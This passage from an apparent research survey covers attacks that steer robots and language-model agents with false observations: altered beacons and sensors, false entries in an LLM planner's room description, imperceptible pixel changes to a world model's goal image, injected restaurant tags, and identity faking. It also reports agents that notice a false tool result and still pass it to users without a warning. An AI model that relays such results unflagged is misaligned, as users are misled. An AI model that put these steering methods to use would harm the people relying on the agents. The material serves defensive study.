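If the defender makes the second beacon slightly harder to alter, raising the cost of altering it to 4, the attacker can no longer alter both it and the third, and the best attack falls to 0.45. Protecting the first beacon, in the busiest corridor, would have achieved nothing, because the attacker would still get 0.55 from the other two even if nobody could alter the first.

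### What the hardness proof protects against

The corridor example is a case of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items of different weights and values to get the highest total value in a bag of limited capacity. The costs correspond to the weights, the corridor probabilities to the values, and the budget to the capacity.

Rahmani and colleagues prove that their problem is at least as hard as the knapsack problem by turning any knapsack problem into a robot problem. The robot moves at random to one of several ordinary places, one for each item, or to a special place. An item's value sets the chance of going to its place. The controller safely takes action *a* in ordinary places and *b* in the special one, but taking *b* in an ordinary place leads to the decoy. The attacker can make an ordinary place look like the special one, at a cost equal to the item's weight. The best set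 of places to disguise then gives the best set of items to pack.

The robot problem is therefore NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case exactly in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

This is weak protection, because an attacker needs only an alteration that works often enough, not the best possible one. Knapsack problems are also fairly easy in practice. If the costs are whole numbers, a standard method finds the exact answer in roughly as many steps as the number of items multiplied by the budget. With 1,000 beacons and a budget of 10,000, that is ten million steps, which a laptop can do in about a second. The general robot problem may be harder, because altering one sensor can change how often the robot passes another, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

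Finding the best attack is also hard for the defender, who has to find it to know how safe the robot is. A defender who checks only some of the possible attacks may miss the best one.

The problem seems to be hard because the attacker must either alter each beacon or leave it alone. The road problem Force Path also becomes hard if the attacker can only close roads rather than add any amount of delay.

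### Solving it anyway

Rahmani and colleagues find the best alteration with integer programming, a method for maximizing a linear formula when some of the variables must be whole numbers. A variable *x* is 1 if the attacker replaces one particular observation with another, and 0 if not. The difficulty is that the equations for *z* then contain products *x* × *z*, which aren't linear. The researchers replace each product with a new variable *l* and require that

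0 ≤ *l* ≤ *x*, and *z* − (1 − *x*) ≤ *l* ≤ *z*

These conditions force *l* to be 0 when *x* is 0 and to equal *z* when *x* is 1, so *l* equals the product of *x* and *z*. Standard software can solve the resulting problem.

They first checked the program on a knapsack problem with five items, with weights from 1 to 5, values of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a capacity of 7. It correctly chose the first, second and fourth items, worth 100. Always taking the item with the most value per unit of weight would have given the first three, worth 90.

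In the main test, a robot crosses a 5×5 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Seven sensors give its approximate position. The center cell is hazardous, and the attacker uses it as the decoy. Without an attack, the robot enters that cell with probability 0.085.

Altering one sensor's signal raises this to 0.720. The signal normally makes the robot go east, and its replacement makes it go north. The most direct route to the hazard then takes four moves, and the robot makes all four as intended with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Longer routes account for the rest. A second alteration raises the total to 0.861, but a third and fourth together add only 0.003, and a larger budget adds nothing. A defender would want to protect the first sensor or two, although the researchers didn't test how much this would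 help.

They then enlarged the grid in steps to 45×45, or 2,025 cells. The largest program had more than 1.6 million variables and 6.2 million constraints. On a computer with 32 GB of memory, it took on the order of 100 seconds to build and less than a minute to solve.

These times show that the method can handle large maps, but they barely test the hardness result, because every grid had the same seven sensors. With the blank reading from unguarded cells, every map had eight possible observations and so 64 yes-or-no variables. An attacker limited to two alterations has only 1,079 options, including doing nothing, and could try them all. A test with hundreds of different sensors would have been more informative.

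### An attacker who knows less but can adapt

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the controller exactly. Suppose the robot in the corridor example actually uses the corridors with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. An attacker who relies on the old figures alters the second and third beacons and succeeds with probability 0.30, when altering the first would have given 0.70. The robot's owner could therefore reduce the attacker's chance of success by secretly changing how often the robot uses each corridor. But if the attacker learns the new probabilities, the best attack succeeds at least half the time however the trips are divided, because the attacker can alter either the first beacon or the other two, and one of these choices always covers at least half the trips.

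Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, study an attacker who knows less but can act at every step. This attacker knows which states a machine can be in and how it can move between them. A self-driving car, for example, might go from keeping its lane to braking or passing. The attacker only has an estimate of what the car normally does in each state, and each attempt to change its action succeeds with some probability α. The chance of moving the car to a given state by aiming for it is

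α + (1 − α) × the chance that the car would have gone there anyway

If an attempt to make the car brake works 30% of the time, and the car would otherwise brake 10% of the time, the chance that it brakes is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

The best attack is then the solution to an ordinary Markov decision process, which can be solved exactly and efficiently. Giving the attacker more freedom makes the calculation easier. This attacker can treat each state separately, while Rahmani's has to spread one budget over the whole map and alter a signal the same way wherever it occurs. But this attacker must know the car's state at every moment and be able to interfere throughout the trip.

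The best attack also depends on what the car is likely to do next. If the attacker wants the car to stop and it tends to brake for hazards, one fake obstacle may be enough. If it tends to drive around them, the attacker would have to fake a blockage across several lanes. The research is still in progress, with a few illustrative settings and no test on a vehicle. It also leaves out failed attempts that make the car do something other than what it had planned or what the attacker wanted.

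### A robot that doubts its sensors

The controller in the grid test acts on every signal it receives, however implausible. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, designed one that estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack. It works in four steps:

1. An anomaly detector raises an alert when part of the state estimate differs from what the controller predicted.
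2. The controller looks up which sensors contribute to that part and updates its suspicion of each one.
3. If it is unsure about a sensor, it can make a small test movement, chosen so that the outcome would look as different as possible with and without that sensor's readings.
4. It switches off sensors it strongly suspects and recalculates its recent state estimates without them.

Tests of the new controller used a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor. Attacks added a constant error to one or more sensors. In the longer attacks, every existing method in the comparison let the pole fall in all 50 runs because it fell back on predictions that drifted away from reality. The new controller failed much less often. Its test movements helped most when the attacker targeted more than one sensor during a run. When an attack on the wheel sensor ended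 while one on the motion sensor continued, a version without test movements kept treating the wheel sensor as compromised for longer than the full version did.

The method needs enough uncompromised sensors to work out the state without the suspect ones. The robot on the grid gets only one signal per cell, so it has no other signal to switch to. It could still keep track of where it might be and flag a signal from a sensor it couldn't have reached yet.

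Such a check also has limits. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes false observations that are statistically undetectable even when the changes are large, because the attacker makes the whole sequence of observations as likely as one the robot would see on a normal trip. The attacks on the cart were much cruder, and the attacker didn't try to evade the detector.

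### Training a robot to expect false observations

Another option is to train the robot while someone feeds it false observations. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested how much this helps. They used Q-learning, in which an agent learns a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state by trial and error, then takes the action with the highest value. The attacker can shift the state the agent observes by only a limited amount.

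They started from a 2024 defense that keeps a set *M* of all the states the agent could really be in. It chooses the action whose worst result is best, which is the action *a* that maximizes

the minimum of *Q*(*m*, *a*) over all *m* in *M*

Suppose the agent could be in either of two cells. Going north is worth 8 in the first cell and −10 in the second, while going east is worth 5 and 3. An agent that believed a report that it was in the first cell would go north. An agent following the worst-case rule compares −10 with 3 and goes east.

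The 2024 defense uses this rule both to make decisions and to calculate values during training, so it was unclear which use protected the agent. The researchers therefore trained another agent on false observations but let it learn values and make its final decisions in the ordinary way. The table shows average scores; higher is better.

| Test | Ordinary agent | Trained on false observations, ordinary decisions | Worst-case rule in training and decisions |
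|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 grid, no attack | 7 | 7 | −687 |
| 5×5 grid, attack | −612 | −564 | −435 |
| Continuous grid, no attack | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Continuous grid, attack | −20.8 | −16.1 | 2.0 |
| Pole balancing, no attack | 500 | 418 | 500 |
| Pole balancing, attack | 300 | 134 | 459 |

Training on false observations did little by itself, and it made pole balancing worse. Most of the protection came from the worst-case rule applied at each decision. The clearest evidence comes from a further test on pole balancing. The researchers added the rule to an ordinary agent that had never trained on false observations, and the agent kept a perfect score of 500 under the same kind of attack.

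The rule can hurt the agent's performance when nobody attacks. On the 5×5 grid, the agent using it did worse without an attack than the ordinary agent did under attack. Its set of possible cells averaged between three and four and rarely shrank to one. On such a small map, some of those cells were often close to a cell with a bomb, so the agent kept avoiding the bomb and used up all 1,000 steps in about 70% of its trips. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that a larger map would reduce this problem, and performance without an attack fell little or not at all in the other two tests. The rule also made decisions take between 2 and 34 times as long, though never much more than a millisecond.

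These attackers were trying to lower the agent's score, so the results mainly measure disruption. An agent that went straight to the bomb would have lost only about 10 to 20 points, so scores hundreds of points below zero mean the attackers mostly kept it wandering. The rule also depends on a known limit to how far an observation can be from the truth. Rahmani's attacker can replace a signal with any other if the budget allows, so the set of possible states might be too large for the rule to be useful.

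### When knowing about the attack doesn't help

A robot that knows how an attacker has altered its beacons can sometimes undo the change. For instance, if the attacker always swaps two beacons, the robot can swap them back. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) prevent this by choosing the alteration at random.

In their model, the agent is in one of several possible worlds, each with different rules for how actions change the state. It knows how likely each world is but not which one is real. During training, the attacker shows it a false world, chosen at random with probabilities that the agent also knows. In the researchers' example, one side sends drones to find out whether the other has a strong air defense. If the other side displays a strong defense half the time, whether or not it has one, the side that sent the drones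 learns nothing.

The researchers prove a minimum for the agent's regret *R*, which is the average reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the real world:

*R* ≥ ε × *P*ₑ

*P*ₑ is the chance that even the best possible guess about which world is real is wrong, and ε is a minimum loss from using any policy other than the best one for that world. With two equally likely worlds and an attack that reveals nothing, *P*ₑ is 0.5. If ε is 4, the agent loses at least 2 on average.

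With more worlds, *P*ₑ can be hard to calculate. The researchers therefore use Fano's inequality, which links it to how much the agent's observations reveal:

*H*(*P*ₑ) + *P*ₑ log *k* ≥ *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *k* is the number of possible worlds and *H*(*P*ₑ) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. *H*(*X*) is the agent's initial uncertainty about the real world *X*, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much the false world *Y* reveals about it. The less the attacker reveals, the more often the agent must guess wrong. The bound is loose for two worlds, where it guarantees only a *P*ₑ of at least about 0.23, but the true value is 0.5.

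In a small example with three states, three actions and two possible worlds, the attack reduced the agent's expected reward by 44.3%, even though the agent made the best possible compromise between the two worlds.

An attacker could do this by relabeling the states at random and keeping the same labels throughout training. The attacker doesn't need to know the world's rules but must control every observation the agent receives.

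"Invincible" applies only under the theorem's conditions. There must be a finite list of possible worlds with known probabilities, each with a different best policy that beats every other policy in that world by more than ε. In many real tasks, some slightly different policy would do almost as well, which makes ε tiny and the guaranteed loss negligible. The agent must also have no other way to learn which world is real. If it kept learning after training from observations the attacker didn't control, it could find out and recover. The theorem guarantees a loss but doesn't determine where the agent ends up, so an attacker could use it to disrupt a robot but not to steer it to a decoy.

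## Language-model and learned planners given a false state of the world

Calculating an attack on a robot that follows beacons requires writing the robot's planner down as a set of rules. Many newer planners are large neural networks whose rules nobody can write down, so researchers feed them false information and measure what happens.

### False entries in a description of the room

Some robots get their plans from a language model whose only view of the room is a written description from other software. The description lists the objects, their properties and locations, what the robot can do with them, how much of the task is done, and whether the last action worked. The model uses this description and the user's request to write a plan, which a separate program turns into movements.

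In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed a few entries in the planner's description of the world but left everything else, including the user's request, unchanged. For example, if the user asks for bread and false entries list it as impossible for the robot to grasp and a tomato as the accepted substitute, a sensible plan will fetch the tomato. The attacker chooses this outcome beforehand. The entries must agree with each other, and they can't mention objects that aren't in the room or add a separate command.

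The researchers tested three language models in three simulated settings. ProgPrompt writes plans for household chores as short programs, VoxPoser plans the movements of a robot arm, and AI2-THOR simulates tasks in indoor rooms. The robots often failed even without an attack, so the results cover only the tasks they could normally complete, which were 25% to 70% of the total. The first figure in each table cell is the share of trials in which the plan adopted the attacker's goal, and the second is the share in which the robot achieved that goal.

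| Model | ProgPrompt | VoxPoser | AI2-THOR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% / 47% | 97% / 42% | 100% / 48% | 99% / 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98% / 64% | 91% / 41% | 48% / 34% | 79% / 46% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 91% / 44% | 100% / 48% | 100% / 50% | 97% / 48% |

The second figure measures steering because it doesn't count a trial as a success if the robot drops the bread or does nothing. By this measure, the attacker got the intended result in slightly less than half the trials. In most of the others, the robot had the attacker's plan but couldn't carry it out, for instance because it couldn't reach the object. The user probably didn't get the bread in those trials either, so they count as disruption. A more capable robot would probably complete more plans, both the attacker's and the user's.

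According to the paper's abstract, the attack improves planning success by "up to 89.32%." That figure is the attack's lead, in percentage points, over the best older attack in one setting, Qwen in AI2-THOR, not its success rate.

Harmless text of the same length and style generally didn't make the robots worse at their tasks, so the false content caused the harm, not the added length. The researchers also wrote the same goals into the description as explicit commands, which in AI2-THOR changed 88% of DeepSeek's plans but only 7% of Luna's and 6% of Qwen's. False entries changed 48% of Luna's plans and all of Qwen's. A model that ignores stray commands may therefore still plan from false facts.

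In a further test, though, the share of plans that adopted the attacker's goal fell from 100% to 12.5% when the false facts were in the wrong kind of entry, and to 37.5% when the entries weren't consistent with each other.

Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a real humanoid robot, which they told to walk a route once and return to its starting point. When the robot's description of the room contained false entries, it left the route partway and walked toward a computer. The researchers wrote that description by hand, and the robot's planner received no camera images. The demonstration therefore shows that a false description can misdirect a real robot, but it doesn't show that an attacker could insert one.

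### A picture of the wrong goal

A person could at least read a written description and look for mistakes. LeWorldModel plans with lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained this small model on recorded images and actions. Its encoder turns an image into a list of 192 numbers, and its predictor estimates how an action will change the list. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and planning works in four steps:

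1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into two lists of numbers.
2. The predictor estimates the list that each of several hundred possible action sequences would lead to.
3. A search keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal's list, tries variations on them, and repeats this many times.
4. The robot carries out the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

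"Closest" means the smallest squared distance between the lists. Suppose each list had only two numbers, the goal was (3,4), and two action sequences led to (3,3) and (1,4). Their squared distances from the goal are 1 and 4, so the search picks the first sequence. If an attacker made the encoder turn the goal picture into (1,4), the squared distances would be 5 and 0, and the search would pick the second sequence.

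Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, did this in Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. They redrew the scene with the block about 17 pixels from its true position and encoded that picture as a list of numbers. A program then searched for changes to the original picture that would bring its encoding close to the false one. In the main test, no pixel value could change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to see.

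An attacker can alter the goal picture once, before the robot starts, so that the robot pursues the wrong goal. The attacker can instead alter the camera frames each time the robot plans, so that the robot has the right goal but misjudges where the block is. The table shows the share of 300 attempts in which the block reached its real goal.

| Change to the image | Goal picture altered | Camera frames altered |
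|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Up to 4 per pixel, chosen by the attacker | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| Up to 8 per pixel, chosen by the attacker | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Up to 8 per pixel, random | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| Undisguised picture of the false scene | 18.3% | 27.0% |

Random noise made no difference even at twice the strength of the main attack. As with the altered weather data, only deliberately chosen changes did harm.

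Disruption alone could explain a fall from 87.0% to 32.3%. The best evidence of steering is where the block ended up. When pixels could change by at most 1, the block finished closer to the false target than to the real goal in 6% of attempts, or about 29% of the failures. When the limit was 8, this happened in 65% of attempts, or about 83% of the failures. The stronger attack therefore caused more failures, and a larger share of them were in the intended direction.

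The block can end up closer to the false target and still be far from it. The paper's appendix gives a stricter count for 50 attempts in the main test, where the attack could change pixels by up to 4. The block still reached its real goal in 15 of them. In another 15, which would have succeeded without the attack, it stopped close enough to the false target to count as a success there if its angle is ignored. In most of the remaining 20, it stopped somewhere else. By this count, the attack steered the block to the false target 30% of the time and disrupted the task somewhat more often.

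The same attack on the goal picture cut success from 86% to 38% when the task was to move between two rooms, and from 61% to 30% when it was to position a robot arm. In a task with a cube, it cut success only from 70% to 54%. In 73% of those attempts, the cube started close enough to its goal that the robot didn't need to move it.

LeWorldModel has a built-in warning signal that compares each new camera image with the one the predictor expected. It flagged a single altered frame every time. When the attacker altered every frame consistently, it flagged only 44% to 59% of the recordings, at a setting that also flagged 5% of normal ones, because a block that is always 17 pixels off still moves naturally. An altered goal picture never triggers the warning, because the predictor doesn't predict the goal.

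The goal picture is part of the user's request, so altering it is closer to changing an instruction than to faking a signal. The camera attack better fits the definition of a false signal and did nearly as much damage.

### Asking the same source again

A language-model agent can query a source again if an answer looks odd. Tao and Yin misled data agents with false sales figures and found that ordinary retries helped when only one result was false. When every retry returned the same false result, agents sometimes checked it and still adopted the wrong answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that an agent can question a result, mention the correct value, and then give the user the false one without a warning.

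Making agents more careful can also have side effects. Zhan and colleagues ran five leading agents more than 11,000 times in their "fake world." Agents that better resisted poisoned search results were often worse at escaping traps that sent them into endless loops.

### Screening by source and expected content

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) proposes a defense that screens a tool's response before the agent reads it. In the paper's example, a user asks for noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. Honest Bowl has a rating of 4.5 and Attacker Noodles has 3.9. Restaurants write their own descriptive tags, and Attacker Noodles uses its tags to claim that its platform rating is 4.9. An agent that accepts this claim orders from Attacker Noodles, and a guard that reviews the order does not flag it, because the user asked for the highest-rated restaurant.

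For responses with a fixed format, PIPES works as follows:

1. It splits the response into fields, such as price, rating and tags.
2. It checks the format of numbers, yes-or-no values and fixed choices, and then treats them as trusted.
3. For each free-text field, it looks up who writes the field and what the field should contain.
4. A language model flags any field that goes beyond this role or contradicts a more trusted source.
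5. The operator decides what to do with flagged fields. In the tests, PIPES deleted them.

The tags fail both checks because tags shouldn't contain platform ratings and this rating contradicts the trusted figure of 3.9. Emails and web pages can legitimately contain almost anything, so PIPES checks their content against what the agent was doing. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, PIPES flags a message from another sender that offers a code.

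Another language model wrote the false content used to test PIPES. After each failure, it received the agent's reasoning and the defense's verdict, and it had up to ten attempts to succeed. The table compares results averaged over six groups of tasks, such as food delivery and travel booking. The last column gives the Gemma agent's average score on tasks without an attack.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded, Gemma 4 31B | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.6 Luna | Ordinary tasks, Gemma |
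|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 21.6% | 90.6% |
| Guard that reviews each action | 21.0% | 14.8% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor, which removes injected instructions | 33.7% | 10.7% | 91.2% |
| DRIFT, which also checks actions against a plan | 11.4% | 7.1% | 83.1% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 1.1% | 92.5% |

With the Gemma agent, 4 of 195 attacks got past PIPES, and with Luna, 3 did. This is a strong result given how much of the defense the attacker could see. But the attacker was also Gemma, and a more capable model might have found more attacks that worked.

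### A plausible value from the right source

PIPES can't catch a plausible false value from a legitimate source unless the value contradicts something that PIPES treats as more trustworthy. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge this, but their tests barely cover such values. For 135 of the 195 attacks, they deliberately excluded cases in which an ordinary value of the field could have led the agent to the attacker's goal. The attacker therefore had to write something out of place, which is what PIPES checks for.

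PIPES is particularly weak against false numbers because it checks only their format and then uses them to evaluate the text around them. If the platform supplied a false rating of 4.9, PIPES would accept it and might delete a truthful review that gave the real figure. The 21.9°C reading from Charles de Gaulle airport would also pass. The false entries about the bread would probably pass too, because they are in the right fields and seem to come from the software that normally writes them.

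A defense needs some knowledge of what can happen in the world to catch such values. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) describe a maintenance agent that receives an estimate that a healthy machine has three cycles of use left. The estimate comes from the right source and in the right format, but acting on it would be an expensive mistake. Their monitor relies on the fact that wear only increases. If the recent estimates for a machine were 60, 59 and 58 cycles, the next should be about 57. The monitor passes the case to a person if the new estimate is far lower than that or higher than the last one.

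On a standard set of engine data, this cut the paper's measure of how often an undetected attacker could succeed from 0.529 to 0.046 for healthy engines, and from 0.151 to 0 for failing engines, where the danger is that the agent skips a repair. The monitor raised a false alarm on 2.7% of normal readings. But few signals follow such a simple law, since a restaurant's rating can rise or fall and a tomato can be almost anywhere in a kitchen.

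### What an outsider could reach

Most of these tests assume the attacker already has access to the system. Liu and colleagues change the text just before the language model reads it, and write that they "do not assume a specific upstream realization." Their figures show the effect of a false entry, but not how likely an attacker is to get one in. An outsider would have to fool the camera or the software that writes the description, and would have little control over which entry changed or how it was worded. Attacks succeeded far less often when the false facts were in the wrong kind of entry, which suggests that an outsider's attack would also work much less often.

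In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) falsifies a simulated robot's lidar readings before they are turned into a short text, such as a note that something is close in front. A language model uses this text to decide how to move. The false readings produced the move the attacker intended in all 30 runs of each of three tests. In one test, the robot stopped although the readings showed a clear path ahead, because they showed obstacles in every other direction. But turning away from an obstacle is correct if the obstacle exists, so the perfect score mainly shows that the model didn't compare the readings with anything else. The attacker also needed access to the robot's internal network, which Dorzhiev points out would also let the attacker command the wheels directly.

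The table compares what each attacker needed with what an outsider could do.

| Attack | What the attacker changed | Could an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| False description of a room | Text inside the robot's software | Only by fooling the software that writes it, which the study didn't test |
| LeWorldModel | Digital images, using the model's public code | Only if the changes survived a real camera, which the study didn't test |
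| False lidar text | Messages on the robot's internal network | Not without access to the network |
| False restaurant tags | The restaurant's own listing | Yes, but without seeing the agent's reasoning |

The LeWorldModel attack would be difficult to carry out by altering the physical scene in front of the camera. A pixel change of 4 in 255 is smaller than the change from an ordinary shift in lighting, and the attacker has to compute new changes for every frame the robot plans from. Cruder methods need no digital access. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes attackers who aim light patterns at a camera or move important objects. An attacker can also leave a written note in the camera's view, as in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). Anyone could leave such a note, but it contains an order instead of a false fact, and the study tested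 it on photographs.

Researchers have paid little attention to planners given a false state of the world. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 58 attacks on robots and similar systems. Half involved cameras or other sensors, and only four directly targeted the planner's picture of the world. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that such counts measure research interest, not danger, and that real-world tests of sensor attacks lag behind digital ones.

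### No documented case in a deployed agent

There seems to be no public report of anyone steering a deployed language-model agent or learned robot planner with false passive signals alone, but two cases come close. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes a BBC journalist who published invented facts in a blog post, which ChatGPT and Google's Gemini soon repeated as true. The journalist needed no access to either system, but the result was a false answer rather than an action. In OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), agents running vending machines gave away stock and lost more than $1,000. But customers had talked them into it, so the agents were responding to requests rather than to by-products of what people did.

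The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The false lidar readings left consistent records in which the robot appeared to stop for a real obstacle, so an investigator with only those records would conclude that the robot had worked correctly.

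## What detection can and cannot catch

The false lidar readings went undetected because they were consistent with each other. Defenders usually look for signals that disagree, and research on electricity grids shows when this check fails.

### Errors that agree with each other

A grid operator can't directly measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the state of the grid from many meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how false readings can corrupt this estimate without raising an alarm. They use a simplified linear model:

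*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, *x* the list of *n* unknown quantities, and *e* the meters' errors. The matrix *H* describes how the layout of the grid turns *x* into readings. The control center finds the best-fitting estimate *x̂*, works out what the meters should have read, *Hx̂*, and subtracts this from the actual readings. If the difference, called the residual, is too large, the center assumes some readings are bad.

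Suppose an attacker adds *a* to the readings. If *a* = *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*, the estimate shifts from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

This equals the old residual, so the test can't detect the attack, however large *c* is.

False traffic counts can pass a consistency check if they agree with each other. Suppose two roads carry 10 and 20 cars a minute into a third road, which carries 30, and each road has a counter. Adding 6 to the first count gives 16, 20 and 30, which is impossible because 16 + 20 is 36. The best fit is 14, 18 and 32, which differs from each count by 2. Adding 6 to both the first and third counts gives 16, 20 and 36, which the best fit matches exactly, because the six invented cars appear both before and after the merge, as real ones would.

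| Counters the attacker controls | What the attacker can fake without a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Any one | Nothing |
| First and third | The number of cars on the first road |
| Second and third | The number of cars on the second road |
| First and second | How the 30 cars divide between the two roads |
| All three | Any traffic that adds up |

The attacker needs to control at least two counters, and must control the third one to change the total. If the defender secures any two counters, every attack is detectable, because two correct counts determine the remaining one.

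Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that in a system with *m* meters and *n* unknowns, control of any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is enough to introduce an undetected error. At the merge, this is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Their largest test grid has 1,122 meters and 299 unknowns, so the formula gives 824. But an attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer. Four were enough to introduce some undetected error, and ten were usually enough to put a chosen error into a chosen quantity.

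The attacker has to know *H* and tamper with the right meters, both of which are difficult. Utilities normally keep the details of their grids secret. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) describes an attack that doesn't require knowing the electrical properties of the lines. Both that attack and the one in *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024) work on the more realistic nonlinear model of a grid. At a road merge, by contrast, anyone can see how the counts should add up.

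Real counters also make mistakes, so the operator has to tolerate some mismatch. Suppose each counter has a typical error of 2 cars and the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of checks. The alarm sounds only if the sum of the first two counts differs from the third by more than about 6.8 cars. Even the clumsy attack, which adds 6 to one counter, would escape a single check about 59% of the time.

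### One party posing as many

At the merge, the defender at least knows that there are three counters, but the operator of a traffic app can't be sure that three matching reports come from three people.

Douceur explains why it is hard to establish that participants are separate. A server sees only messages from strangers. Without an authority to vouch for them, two strangers can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. But someone with 20 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pose as 20 participants, and making the puzzles harder would exclude the weakest one.

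The server also has to test everyone at once. Otherwise an attacker can pass the test under one name, then reuse the same computer to pass it under another. Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem, because attackers who control enough accepted identities can vouch for any number of fakes. The co-location edges proposed for Waze limit this by starting from trusted places. If participants do the testing themselves, they all have to do it at the same time, which is unrealistic in a large network.

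If each attacker can present *g* identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of bad participants. A median tolerates just under half bad identities, so with *g* = 20 the limit is about 2.5% of participants. This underestimates the limit, because fakes also increase the total number of identities. With 20 honest drivers, one attacker's 20 identities match the number of honest ones, and that attacker is 4.8% of the 21 participants.

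Many systems implicitly rely on an authority. For example, an app that requires a phone number depends on how carefully mobile carriers issue numbers.

### The price of a fake identity

If a system can't exclude fake identities, it can make them expensive. An attack still pays if

*p* × *B* > *F* + *n* × *c*

where *B* is what the attacker gains from success, *p* the chance of success, *n* the number of identities needed, *c* the cost of each, and *F* all other costs.

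Companies openly sell phone verifications for fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table uses those prices to show the cost of outnumbering twenty honest drivers or creating a larger crowd.

| Country | One verification | 21 verifications | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|---|
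| Japan | $4.93 | $103.53 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $68.04 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5.46 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1.68 | $80 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and photo ID rules. Working accounts may cost more than the table shows, because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time, while another's worked over 90%.

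Making each identity more expensive helps only when an attacker needs many of them. It does almost nothing to protect a quiet road where one slow phone can look like a traffic jam, or a bet that depends on a single thermometer, as at the Paris station.

How long an identity lasts also matters. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, compare resources that an attacker can buy once and reuse with ones that the attacker has to supply again in every period. For the second kind, the cost grows in proportion to both the number of identities and the length of the attack. Suppose an attacker wants 500 identities and can either buy 500 phones at $50 each or pay 500 people $2 a week to pass a regular test:

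| Length of attack | Phones | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $25,000 | $1,000 |
| 25 weeks | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 100 weeks | $25,000 | $100,000 |

A weekly test is the better defense against a long campaign, but an attack that needs only one evening can evade it much more easily.

### Proving that there is a person

Proof of personhood tries to give each person only one identity. Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, did this without a central authority. Every one to three weeks, all its users had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. This resembled the simultaneous test that Douceur described, with human attention as the limited resource.

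Idena's puzzles kept out bots, but some people began to control others' accounts. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, found that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, though they made up less than 0.6% of the network's entities. Many had paid people to pass the test and hand over their secret keys. The rewards that attracted these "puppeteers" were only $2 to $14 per account per period. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so the paper is unlikely to exaggerate the network's failure.

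World, a Tools for Humanity project, verifies people by scanning their irises and says it has verified about 18 million. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World launched tools for banks in October that also cover AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each person at most one root credential and tying all of that person's agents to it. Other agents could then detect when ten seemingly unrelated agents all act for the same person.

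Iris scans have met strong resistance from regulators, partly because a person can't replace an iris after a leak. In November 2025, Thailand ordered the company behind World to delete 1.2 million scans, according to Smalley's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025), which also lists bans in Brazil, the Philippines, Indonesia and Kenya. Kenya's High Court had ruled the collection unlawful, citing inadequate privacy assessments and concerns about coerced consent. The company had offered people 25 of its digital tokens for a scan, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' iris data after High Court ruling* (2026). Spain's regulator issued a warning in February 2026, before a planned relaunch in Barcelona, but the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that the company had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns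 World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026).

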